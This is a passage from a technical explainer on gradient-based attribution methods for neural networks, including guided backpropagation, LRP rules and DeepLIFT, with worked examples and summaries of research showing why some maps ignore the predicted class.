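f = a1 + 10·a2 − 100·a3 + 1000·a4 + constant

at the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The four contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. They want the signal to go through a2, which contributes the most in the positive direction. They reject a rule based on absolute size, which would choose a3, because a classifier picks the class with the largest logit. But a3 has five times the effect of a2, and a map that leaves it out gives a poor account of why f has the value it has.

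Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so τ stays near zero for percentiles between about 20 and 80, and the maps resemble guided backpropagation times the input. Kim and colleagues found that they needed percentiles above 80 for the maps to highlight important regions instead of reconstructing the image, and they used 98 for their main comparisons.

RectGrad also gave very low scores to the random patch in the RectGrad paper's CIFAR-10 experiment. The paper presents this as a success, but the network can be sensitive to a patch that is useless for the task. A score near zero can then correctly reflect that the patch is useless but fail to show that it affects the network's output.

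### Software can miss a ReLU

These rules are easy to apply incorrectly. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, implements both deconvolution and guided backpropagation with hooks, small functions that edit the signal during the backward pass. It attaches them to ReLUs that the model defines as modules (objects of the class torch.nn.ReLU). PyTorch also lets programmers call ReLU as a plain function, and the hooks don't reach those calls. Captum's documentation for both methods warns that the library then fails to override the gradients properly.

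A missed ReLU keeps its ordinary gradient. If the example network used function calls for the input ReLUs and modules for a and b, guided backpropagation at (3, 1) would return (2, −1), which is the plain gradient. If a network has no ReLU modules, both methods return the plain gradient without raising an error. The code also leaves activations such as GELU untouched, since they belong to other classes.

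The documentation of MindSpore, a framework from Huawei, has a similar note that results will be incorrect unless the ReLUs are objects of the right kind. Facebook's TorchRay library instead redefines the ReLU function while it computes the map, which should also cover ReLUs called as functions. A simple check in any library is to compute the plain gradient too and compare the two maps. If they are identical, the hooks may have missed the ReLUs.

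### Are the maps gradients of anything?

With one hidden layer, guided backpropagation does compute a gradient. Consider a network

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where vᵢ is the output weight of unit i, and wᵢ and cᵢ are its input weights and bias. The signal that reaches unit i is vᵢ. Guided backpropagation removes it if vᵢ is negative and otherwise treats the unit like the ordinary gradient. The map is therefore the exact gradient of the network with all its negative output weights deleted.

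That network can behave very differently from the original. The function ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) is always zero, so neither input affects it. Guided backpropagation deletes the second term and returns (1, 1) for positive inputs.

With more layers, there may not be any such function. The first output of the example network has two layers of ReLUs, counting those on the inputs. Where x1 is less than 2·x2, guided backpropagation gives (1, 1), and on the other side of that border it gives (2, 0). The border runs in the direction (2, 1), along which the two slopes are

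1·2 + 1·1 = 3 and 2·2 + 0·1 = 4

The boundary test requires them to be equal, and they are not, so no continuous function has this map as its gradient. The true gradient passes the test, but this map fails because the gradient's −1 is replaced with 0 on only one side.

Deconvolution passes the test. For the first output, it returns (2, 0) at every positive input, which is the gradient of 2·x1. This is no accident, because without max-pooling nothing in its backward pass depends on the input. If we start from the same signal, we get the same map for every image. (Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's activation instead of 1, but this only rescales the map.)

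Max-pooling makes the deconvolution map depend on the image again, and deconvolution can then fail the test too. Suppose a pooling unit above the input ReLUs computes max(x1 + 2·x2, 3·x1 − x2). Deconvolution gives (1, 2) when the first entry is larger and (3, 0) when the second is. The entries are equal along the direction (3, 2), where these two maps give slopes of 7 and 9.

Passing the test does not make deconvolution the more faithful method. The network's first output always depends on x2, which the function 2·x1 ignores. The gradient of that output is (2, −1) or (1, 1), while the gradient of 2·x1 is (2, 0), so the two gradients differ in every region. This is worse than treating the gate of a as open everywhere, which gives the correct gradient wherever the gate is actually open.

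RectGrad provides another example. Suppose it passes back only the larger product in each layer. For positive inputs, unit b always has a larger product than unit a, and the larger input then has a larger product than the smaller one. Before the final multiplication by the input, the map is therefore (1, 0) when x1 is larger and (0, 1) when x2 is. This is the gradient of max(x1, x2), a continuous function that has little to do with the one this network computes.

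A constant map always passes because it is the gradient of a linear function, so a rule that returned (7, 7) for every network and every input would pass. A map is faithful in the sense of local slope only if the function it is the gradient of is also close to the one the network computes.

### Why the maps look like the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the outlines in these maps are mostly a partial copy of the image rather than evidence of which parts the network relies on. Their central result is about a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

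The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, then ReLUs, then a fully connected layer that produces the logits. There are no biases, and every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let y be one patch of the image and w one filter. The filter's unit is open at that patch if w · y > 0. Call the output weight that connects this unit to the chosen logit v. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up

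max(v, 0) · w · gate

over all the filters and puts the result back where the patch was. With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average value. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this average is the average of max(v, 0) times the average of w · gate.

The first factor is positive because the rule has removed the negative output weights. The second factor recovers the image patch, up to scale. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, but the open ones all have a positive dot product with the patch. When we average them, their components at right angles to the patch cancel, leaving only the direction of the patch. For example, if the patch is (1, 0), the open filters are those with a positive first entry. Their second entries average to zero, so the result is a multiple of (1, 0).

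The formula therefore reproduces each patch, rescaled to a standard length. To extend this result to the whole image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches start with the same length and ignore the image's edges. Patches in real photographs differ in length, so the formula predicts a copy of the image in which weak patches are stronger than in the original. This prediction doesn't depend on the chosen class.

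The published proof incorrectly describes the closed filters as spread over a plane, when they contribute exactly zero. Their average is zero either way, so the result still holds.

This requires both conditions in the guided rule. If we keep the negative output weights, as the gradient does, v averages to zero and only random noise is left. If we drop the forward gate, as deconvolution does, the filters average to zero and we get noise again.

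The small filters of convolutional networks matter because the number of filters required grows with the number of entries in each one. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer with 3 × 3 × 3 filters needs at most about a thousand of them to bring the error in the average below 0.1. A fully connected layer would need far more units, since each takes the whole image as input, which has about 150,000 entries in a standard ImageNet network.

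Real deconvolution maps are not noise, which Nie and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. After a ReLU, no entry in a pooling window is negative, so the maximum is positive unless every entry is zero. If the signs of four entries before the ReLU were independent and equally likely, all four would be zero one time in sixteen. Sending the signal to the maximum therefore usually means sending it to an open unit, so the pooling switches roughly replace the missing forward gates. Open units that are not the maximum receive nothing, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

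The analysis of deeper networks approximates the signal that reaches the first layer as independent, zero-mean noise, so the same averaging applies. This ignores the correlation between a weight and the gate it helps to open, which is what recovers the image in the first layer. Including that correlation would add a component that varies with the layer's activations to the signal, which would probably strengthen the copying.

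For trained networks, the argument is informal. Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map is only a partial copy of the image. To explain why the map still doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues look at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The weights into two of its units have nearly the same histogram, and they infer that all its units have nearly the same modified gradient with respect to the image. This doesn't follow, because the weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but point in opposite directions. So the case for trained networks rests on the experiments.

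### What the experiments found

Nie and colleagues first tested the theory on random networks, using a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and deconvolution produced noise. Adding a max-pooling layer made the cat appear in the deconvolution map too. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, guided backpropagation did worse than in a convolutional network with 64 filters. These results closely match the predictions. They also fit the later finding that guided maps look much the same when random weights replace a classifier's trained ones. Sarpong and Commey class that finding as empirical rather than a theorem.

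Three experiments used a trained VGG-16. In the first, the researchers picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two logits' attribution maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both the trained network and a random one.

For the second, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two stayed almost the same. This is only one image, and even a method that depended on the network's decision could highlight the same animal for both labels. The measurements on 10,000 images make the result more convincing.

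The third experiment tested which layers shape the guided map. The researchers loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, loading the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. The researchers also randomised single layers of the trained network. The map became blurry when the first layer was random, kept much of the background when a middle layer was random, and was clean when a layer near the end of the convolutional part was random.

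In Nie and colleagues' third experiment, the guided backpropagation map depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, since they determine which patches remain, but it is almost independent of the fully connected layers, which turn those features into a class. In their side-by-side comparison, the map looks a lot like the output of an edge detector, except that it also filters out some of the background. The experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that guided backpropagation and deconvolution are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions.

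Kim and colleagues hoped RectGrad would avoid the problem. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to it, because the product of activation and signal is not normally distributed and the threshold varies between layers. RectGrad could still have the problem, though. In their test with slightly altered images, the RectGrad maps often changed along with the predicted class, but for some images they barely changed. However, *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) found that RectGrad was as insensitive to random weights as guided backpropagation.

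### Do the maps still reflect what the network uses?

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the earlier theories are too weak to explain these maps. It proposes that the maps align with the input through activated weights, which are the weights of units whose gates are open. On this account, the maps still reflect information that the model uses, so they can help us interpret its decisions.

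The guided backpropagation map aligns with the input to some extent whatever the weights are. For the ordinary gradient in a network without biases, the products of each unit's backpropagated signal and its activation sum to the output at every layer. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, which can only raise this sum because activations are never negative. The guided map times the input therefore sums to at least the output, and never to less than zero.

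In the example network at (3, 1), the guided totals are 6 and 4, while the outputs are 5 and 3. The mismatch is larger for the output a − 2·b, which is −7 at the same input and has gradient (−1, −4). Guided backpropagation deletes the signal at b and returns (1, 0), which gives a positive total of 3 even though raising either input would lower the output.

This argument has an advantage over the theory of Nie and colleagues because it doesn't need random weights. But positive alignment alone can't explain why a map looks like a photograph. For a class with a positive logit, the ordinary gradient of such a network is also positively aligned with the image, yet it looks noisy. The alignment must also be strong, and in random networks averaging over many filters makes it strong.

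The experiments with partly trained networks support the claim that the maps reflect information the model uses, if "uses" means that the convolutional layers respond to a patch and pass something on. The claim is false in general if "uses" means that the patch affects the chosen output. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) is always zero, but both inputs get a positive score. Replacing the fully connected layers of a trained VGG-16 with random ones changes what the network does with every feature but hardly changes the guided backpropagation map.

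Zeiler and Fergus had already observed this distinction when they checked their pictures by sliding a grey square over the image. Covering the region highlighted in a feature map's picture sharply reduced that map's activity, so the picture correctly showed what the hidden feature responded to. But the most active feature wasn't always the one that mattered most to the classifier. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on the dog.

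## Why do rules that pass back only positive contributions barely depend on the class?

Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals, and its maps are nearly the same for every class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output among the inputs, but a widely used version has the same defect. A theorem about matrix products explains most of the defect in this version of LRP.

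### Sharing out the output

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a quantity called relevance. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the output itself. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which imposes completeness at every layer and makes the relevances of the pixels sum to the output.

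Conservation alone doesn't determine how the output is divided among the pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two silly ways to satisfy it: spread the output evenly over all the pixels, or assign it all to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can meet.

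Their basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit k with weight wᵢₖ, its contribution is zᵢₖ = aᵢ·wᵢₖ, and it receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · zᵢₖ / (sum of all contributions to k)

In the example network at (3, 1), the first output is 5 = 1 + 4, so a receives 1 and b receives 4. The value of a is 3 − 2, so a passes 3 to x1 and −2 to x2. The value of b is 3 + 1, so b passes 3 to x1 and 1 to x2. The totals are (6, −1), the same as Gradient×Input.

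The two methods always agree on networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. To see why, suppose that the relevance of unit k equals aₖ·gₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to aₖ. This holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. If the gate of k is open, aₖ is the sum of the contributions to k, so it cancels with the denominator and leaves Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢ·wᵢₖ·gₖ. Summing over every k that i feeds gives aᵢ times the gradient at i. If the gate is closed, aₖ is zero, so k passes on no relevance. A max-pooling unit passes all its relevance to its largest input, which is also where the gradient goes.

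The argument holds only if the bias counts as one of the contributions and keeps its share. With a bias of 1 inside b, the first output is 6. The bias keeps 1, and the inputs again get (6, −1). Sixt and colleagues therefore classify the basic rule as a gradient method rather than a modified one.

### The z+ rule

The z+ rule ignores negative contributions:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · zᵢₖ⁺ / (sum of the positive contributions to k)

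where z⁺ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For the first output, a again receives 1 and b receives 4. Only x1 contributes positively to a, so x1 takes all of a's relevance. Unit b divides its 4 into 3 and 1 as before. The map is (4, 1).

The second output is 3 = 4 − 1. Only b contributes positively, so it receives the whole 3 and passes it back in a 3:1 ratio, which gives (2.25, 0.75). The two maps point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). The two Gradient×Input maps, (6, −1) and (0, 3), have a cosine similarity of about −0.16.

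A reader of the z+ map for the second output would conclude that x1 matters three times as much as x2. That ranking is wrong in both senses of "faithful". The slopes for x1 and x2 are 0 and 3, and setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, compared with 3 for x2.

The z+ rule can also be written as a gradient substitution. Gibaru and Nyiri show that it equals the input times a backward pass in which negative weights are set to zero and the gate of each ReLU is its output divided by its positive input. Unit a gets a positive input of 3 and outputs 1, so its gate is ⅓. The factor for x1 is then ⅓ + 1 = 4/3, and multiplying it by the input, 3, gives 4.

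This fractional gate has the advantage of shrinking gradually to zero as the unit closes. When the input changes from (3, 1.49) to (3, 1.51), the z+ map for the first output moves from about (3.02, 1.49) to (3, 1.51), while Gradient×Input jumps from (6, −1.49) to (3, 1.51). That is why the z+ map barely changed when Gibaru and Nyiri added faint noise to their images.

However, the factors are not the gradient of any function, even inside one linear region. If they were the two slopes of one smooth function, the rate at which the factor for x1 changes with x2 would equal the rate at which the factor for x2 changes with x1. While the gate of a is open, the factor for x1 is 2 − 2·x2/x1, which changes with x2, but the factor for x2 is 1, which doesn't change with x1.

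### Two other routes to the same rule

Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, uses the z+ rule under another name. It treats a unit's relevance as the probability that a random walk from the output down through the network passes through that unit.

Deep Taylor decomposition, the method of Montavon and colleagues, uses calculus to derive the z+ rule. For each unit, it looks for a root point, an input at which the unit's value is zero. Each input's relevance is the unit's slope with respect to that input, times the input's change from the root point. For unit a at (3, 1), lowering x1 alone until the unit reaches zero gives the root point (2, 1). Input x1 then gets 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 and x2 gets −2 × (1 − 1) = 0, as under the z+ rule. In general, shrinking all the positive contributions by the same proportion until the unit reaches zero produces the z+ rule.

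### Letting some negative relevance back in

The αβ rule of Bach and colleagues shares out positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (α · share of the positive contributions − β · share of the negative contributions)

with α − β = 1, so that the total is conserved. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. The most common choice with a negative part is α = 2 and β = 1. For the second output of the example, b then receives 6 and a receives −3, and the final map is (−1.5, 4.5).

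The αβ rule has a gap when a unit has no negative contributions, as is the case for both the first output and b. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the literature on the rule leaves this case implicit, and that common implementations drop the missing term. Dropping it doubles the relevance passing through such a unit. The scores for the first output would then be (16, 2), which sum to 18 instead of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri use the z+ rule at these units instead, which gives (5, 0).

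| Rule at (3, 1) | First output | Second output | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, or Gradient×Input | (6, −1) | (0, 3) | −0.16 |
| z+ rule | (4, 1) | (2.25, 0.75) | 0.997 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 and the fallback | (5, 0) | (−1.5, 4.5) | −0.32 |

In a network this small, the αβ rule separates the outputs well. Depth changes that.

### Why the class drops out

We can write one layer of the z+ rule as a matrix Z, whose entry in row i and column k is the fraction of unit k's relevance that goes to unit i. The map is then a product,

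map = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

where v holds the value of the chosen output in that output's position and zeros elsewhere. For a fixed image, choosing another class changes v and nothing else. Every entry of every Z is zero or positive.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as it gets longer. A rank-one matrix has the form c γᵀ, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. Multiplying it by v gives (γ · v) c, so v can only rescale c or flip its sign. People usually normalise a map before displaying it, which removes the difference in scale.

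In the example, the columns of Z₁ are (1, 0) for unit a and (¾, ¼) for unit b, which are 18.4 degrees apart. If neither a nor b receives negative relevance, the map is a nonnegative mixture of these columns, so its direction lies between them. The next matrix has columns (⅕, ⅘) and (0, 1), one for each output. Multiplying Z₁ by this matrix gives the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.75, 0.25), which are only 4.4 degrees apart. Another layer on top could only mix these two columns, so its maps would lie within the same 4.4 degrees.

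The proof turns this picture into an inequality. Scale the columns of the product so far to length 1 and call them u₁, u₂ and so on. Let s be the cosine of the widest angle between any two of them. Multiplying by one more matrix creates new columns of the form Σ pᵢuᵢ and Σ qⱼuⱼ, where no p or q is negative. Their dot product is

Σ pᵢqⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ) ≥ s · (Σ pᵢ)(Σ qⱼ)

because each uᵢ · uⱼ is at least s. By the triangle inequality, the two new columns are no longer than Σ pᵢ and Σ qⱼ. Dividing by the lengths shows that the cosine between them is at least s. So the widest angle can never grow from one layer to the next, and since s cannot exceed 1, it must settle at some limit.

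It remains to show that the limit is 1. Sixt and colleagues suppose that it is smaller and find that s would then grow infinitely often by a factor bounded away from 1, so it would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The argument requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit matrix with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix shows why the last condition is needed, since multiplying a matrix by it never brings the columns closer in direction.

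Negative numbers break the inequality. For the second output, the basic rule assigns relevance −1 to a, which passes (−3, 2) to the inputs, and b adds (3, 1). The sum, (0, 3), is far outside the cone.

The theorem covers infinitely long products, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns were parallel to within rounding error, even when half the entries were zero. Convolutions slow the convergence because a small filter only mixes nearby positions. With 1 × 1 filters, relevance converges separately at each position and never across the image.

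The vector c still depends on the image and on the weights of the early layers. The fractions in each Z come from that image's activations, so the maps change from photograph to photograph. They also tend to highlight objects, which makes them easy to trust. But they lose the information in the last layers, where the network turns features into a class.

### The experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, along with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images.

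One test used a structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit. The methods that the theorem covers and several others that drop or suppress negative signals scored very close to 1, while the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z+ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

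When Sixt and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, from the last layer towards the first, the methods fell into the same two groups. Maps in the first group stayed similar to the originals even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map, so they also measured similarity using the negated map and kept the higher score.

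When the output is negative, the z+ rule can assign negative relevance to the only unit that increases the output. For example, the output a − 2·b is −7 at (3, 1). Only a contributes positively, so it receives the whole −7 and passes it to x1, which gives the map (−7, 0). Gradient×Input gives (−3, −4). The derivation by Montavon and colleagues, however, assumes that the output is never negative.

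The most direct test starts from random numbers instead of a class. The researchers replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, passed each one back, and measured the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. They used five random vectors per image. If the matrices have collapsed to rank one, two unrelated starting vectors end up parallel. Every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance feed into each other, reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the small six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

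The theorem does not cover all of these methods. With α = 2 and β = 1, the matrices contain negative entries, yet the maps still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps converged considerably on ResNet-50, while on VGG-16 they depended more on the starting vector but were also noisier. PatternAttribution, which weights each connection by a direction estimated from data, also converged, but the explanation for this relies on measurements of one set of trained weights. Positivity is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a rule's maps to barely depend on the class.

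*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* independently reached a similar result. On VGG-16, the correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes was 0.99 for the z+ rule and 0.59 for the basic rule. The paper also measured how often the brightest point of each class's map fell on the right object in photographs containing several kinds of object. For the z+ rule, this happened 50.6 percent of the time, and 50.0 percent when the top class's map was used for every class, so computing a separate map for each class made almost no difference. For the basic rule, the same substitution lowered the figure from 51.1 to 44.2 percent. The basic rule's maps do depend on the class, but they weren't much better than the z+ maps at finding the object.

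This defect went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard image datasets label one object per picture, as Sixt and colleagues point out. A map that highlights the main object therefore looks right for the right class. There is also no known correct map to compare with, and it is easy to blame an odd one on the network. Sixt and colleagues accept that the defect may be harmless in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

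### Mixed and contrastive rules

Practitioners often apply different rules to different layers. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains tissue classifiers with the αβ rule in the convolutional layers and a stabilised basic rule in the dense layer. The stabilised rule adds a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

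This brings back some dependence on the class. If we use the basic rule at the output of the example network and the z+ rule below it, the second output assigns −1 to a and 4 to b, and the map is (2, 1). Its cosine similarity to the first output's map, (4, 1), is 0.976, compared with 0.997 before. The basic rule restores the negative sign in the last layer, but the map still combines only two nearby directions from the layer below.

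Sixt and colleagues saw the same effect in full-size networks. When they randomised the last layers of VGG-16, maps from mixed rules changed only coarsely. Whole areas of the image became stronger or weaker, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. Convergence starts as soon as the backward pass reaches the layers that use the αβ rule, so the dense layers can affect the relative strength of areas but not the detail within them. On ResNet-50, even this effect on areas mostly disappears, because the final averaging step sends the same signal to every position of a 7 × 7 grid, and a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix signals across a grid that small.

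Contrastive LRP, from Gu and colleagues, computes a z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive part. In the example, the scaled maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.75, 0.25), so the result is (0.05, 0) for the first output and (0, 0.05) for the second. This correctly links x2 to the second output, but the difference between the two maps is small and shrinks with every added layer.

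Zhang and colleagues had also noticed the lack of class sensitivity, and proposed a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop. At the final dense layer, it subtracts the relevance that the same rule would give if all the weights had the opposite sign. This creates negative entries and makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but only at that layer. Sixt and colleagues expect class sensitivity to disappear again in a network with more dense layers below the final one.

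### What relevance was supposed to measure

A defender of LRP could object that slopes are the wrong standard, because relevance is meant to account for the output's value rather than predict how the output responds to a small change. The investment example of Ancona and colleagues shows that these two tasks can have different correct answers.

An attribution has to account for a different output value for each class. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, states that the method works separately for each possible target class and indicates whether each input counts for or against it. The z+ rule gives all inputs scores with the same sign as the output, so it cannot show evidence against a class when the output is positive. Bach and colleagues had used a rule with this property as a warning example. It conserved relevance, but they considered it unrealistic for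 many classification problems that all inputs should have scores of the same sign.

Montavon and colleagues state explicitly that positive maps assume the model contains no contradictory evidence. The second output of the example violates this assumption because *a* counts against that output. Any classifier whose last layer has useful negative weights also violates it.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the method, which was meant to justify the choice of rule, leaves that choice open. They prove that if the root points stay constant when the input to a layer changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of Gradient×Input. If the root points move with the input, the method can justify any map.

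Even for a single unit, the relevances depend heavily on the root point. For unit a at (3, 1), the root (0, 0) gives relevances of (3, −2), the root (2, 1) gives (1, 0), and the root (10, 5) gives (−7, 8). Each pair sums to the unit's value of 1. The user's choice of root points, not the Taylor expansion, therefore determines whether the final map depends on the class.

Sixt and Landgraf also show that the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. The standard fast version of the method doesn't enforce this, and in a small network they found a substantial number of inputs whose roots were outside the region.

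Arras and colleagues replied to the 2020 experiments in 2022, claiming that deep Taylor explanations do not have the reported problems. Sixt and Landgraf reran that study and took it as a further sign that explanations are hard to judge by experiment. The theorem still holds, because it follows from the signs of the matrices and does not depend on how well the maps score on a benchmark.

### Three derivations from 2026

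Gibaru and Nyiri derive the LRP rules from an entropy principle. Of all the ways to send relevance back through the network without creating or losing any, they pick the one whose proportions at each unit are closest to a chosen reference. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are equal. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, using the positive contributions gives the z+ rule, and using a weighted mixture gives the αβ rule.

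The minimum is always zero, so the minimizing flow equals the reference. The principle puts the rules in a common form and fixes the αβ rule's conservation problem, but it gives no reason to prefer one reference over another, as Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge. It also doesn't restore the maps' dependence on the class. On VGG-16, the maps for the top two classes ranked the pixels almost identically under every rule Gibaru and Nyiri tried except the basic one.

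Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, change the network's form instead. They rewrite it as a difference g − h of two networks that have only non-negative weights, using the identity

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q

This step loses nothing, because the negative weights remain as connections between the two parts. The first output of the example becomes [max(x1, 2·x2) + x1 + x2] − 2·x2, or 7 − 2 at (3, 1). The second becomes [x1 + 3·x2] − max(x1, 2·x2), or 6 − 3. SplitLRP starts from the positive part for the chosen class and applies the basic rule, which gives attributions of (6, 1) for the first output and (3, 3) for the second. Their cosine similarity is 0.81, so the split distinguishes these two outputs better than the z+ rule does.

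In a deep network, I would not expect that to last, and the reason is the theorem again.

 

All the weights are non-negative, so with non-negative activations every matrix in the backward pass is non-negative too, and relevance should converge as it does under the z+ rule. Zimmermann and Loho subtract one stream's relevance from the other's at the end, but the difference between two fixed patterns is also fixed.

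None of the measures in their main comparison tests whether maps differ between classes, but another of their experiments is suggestive. They pass ordinary gradients through the split network and subtract a common offset to keep the values from exploding. Without the offset, the brightest point of the map fell on the object in 40 percent of VGG-16 images, compared with 46 percent for random maps, and the maps hardly reacted to changes in the image. The figure was 90 percent with the largest offset, which leaves a multiple of the ordinary gradient, and peaked at 96 percent with a somewhat smaller offset. We would expect this if a large shared component had been masking the informative part.

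*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. The turn passes to the opponent when a move crosses a negative weight. When both players follow suitable equilibrium strategies, an input's αβ score is the output multiplied by the difference between the weight of the paths that reach that input on one player's turn and the weight of those that reach it on the other's. A second version of the game yields the gradient. The paper thus derives the general αβ rule, a derivation that deep Taylor decomposition had left open.

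The game also partly answers the criticism. When the researchers randomised a network's weights from the output downwards, the distribution of paths changed sharply at the first randomised layer, even where the maps stayed similar. So the backward calculation does contain information about the later layers, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel removes it. People look at the map, though, and the researchers accept that the criticism still holds there. On a vision transformer, the αβ maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of all the methods tested.

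## Can the slope between two points replace the derivative?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of saturation, where an input affects the output but has a gradient of zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so Gradient×Input gives x a score of 0, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would make the output 0. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also give x a score of 0, because they delete negative signals and the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1.

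Sundararajan and colleagues turn the complaint into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

### The Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method of *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline. Its Rescale rule then replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity f with the secant slope

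(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z and z′ are the numbers that enter the nonlinearity in the two runs. Linear layers keep their weights, and the backward pass multiplies and adds as usual. At the end, each input's factor is multiplied by the difference between the input and its baseline value. When z and z′ almost coincide, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

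In the example, as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the secant slope is ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the factor for x is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Its score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the final output.

In a network of linear layers and one-input nonlinearities, the scores always sum to the change in the network's output. At every layer, the contributions to a unit add up to the change in its input, z − z′, and multiplying by the secant slope turns that sum into the change in the unit's output.

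The Rescale rule can also remove jumps in attribution. For ReLU(x − 10), Gradient×Input gives 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it. With a baseline of 0, Rescale gives 0.1 at x = 10.1, which is the unit's actual output. The slope still jumps if a unit's baseline value z′ is 0, because the secant slope is then 0 for every negative z and 1 for every positive z, just like the derivative. Every unit in the example network has z′ = 0 when the baseline is all zeros.

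DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for Integrated Gradients. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through concepts, still presents DeepLIFT as the alternative that needs less computation for this reason.

### What the secant slope averages

For a smooth function, the mean value theorem guarantees that the secant slope equals the derivative somewhere between the two points. This fails for ReLU, whose slope between −1 and 1 is ½ but whose derivative is 0 or 1 wherever it exists. Lebourg's version of the theorem for nonsmooth functions uses the Clarke subdifferential instead of the derivative.

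We can check it for ReLU directly. If both numbers are positive, the secant slope is 1. If both are negative, it is 0. If one is p and the other is −q, with p and q positive, the slope is

p / (p + q)

which is between 0 and 1. The interval from −q to p contains the kink, where the Clarke subdifferential is [0, 1], so the secant slope is one of the generalized derivatives there.

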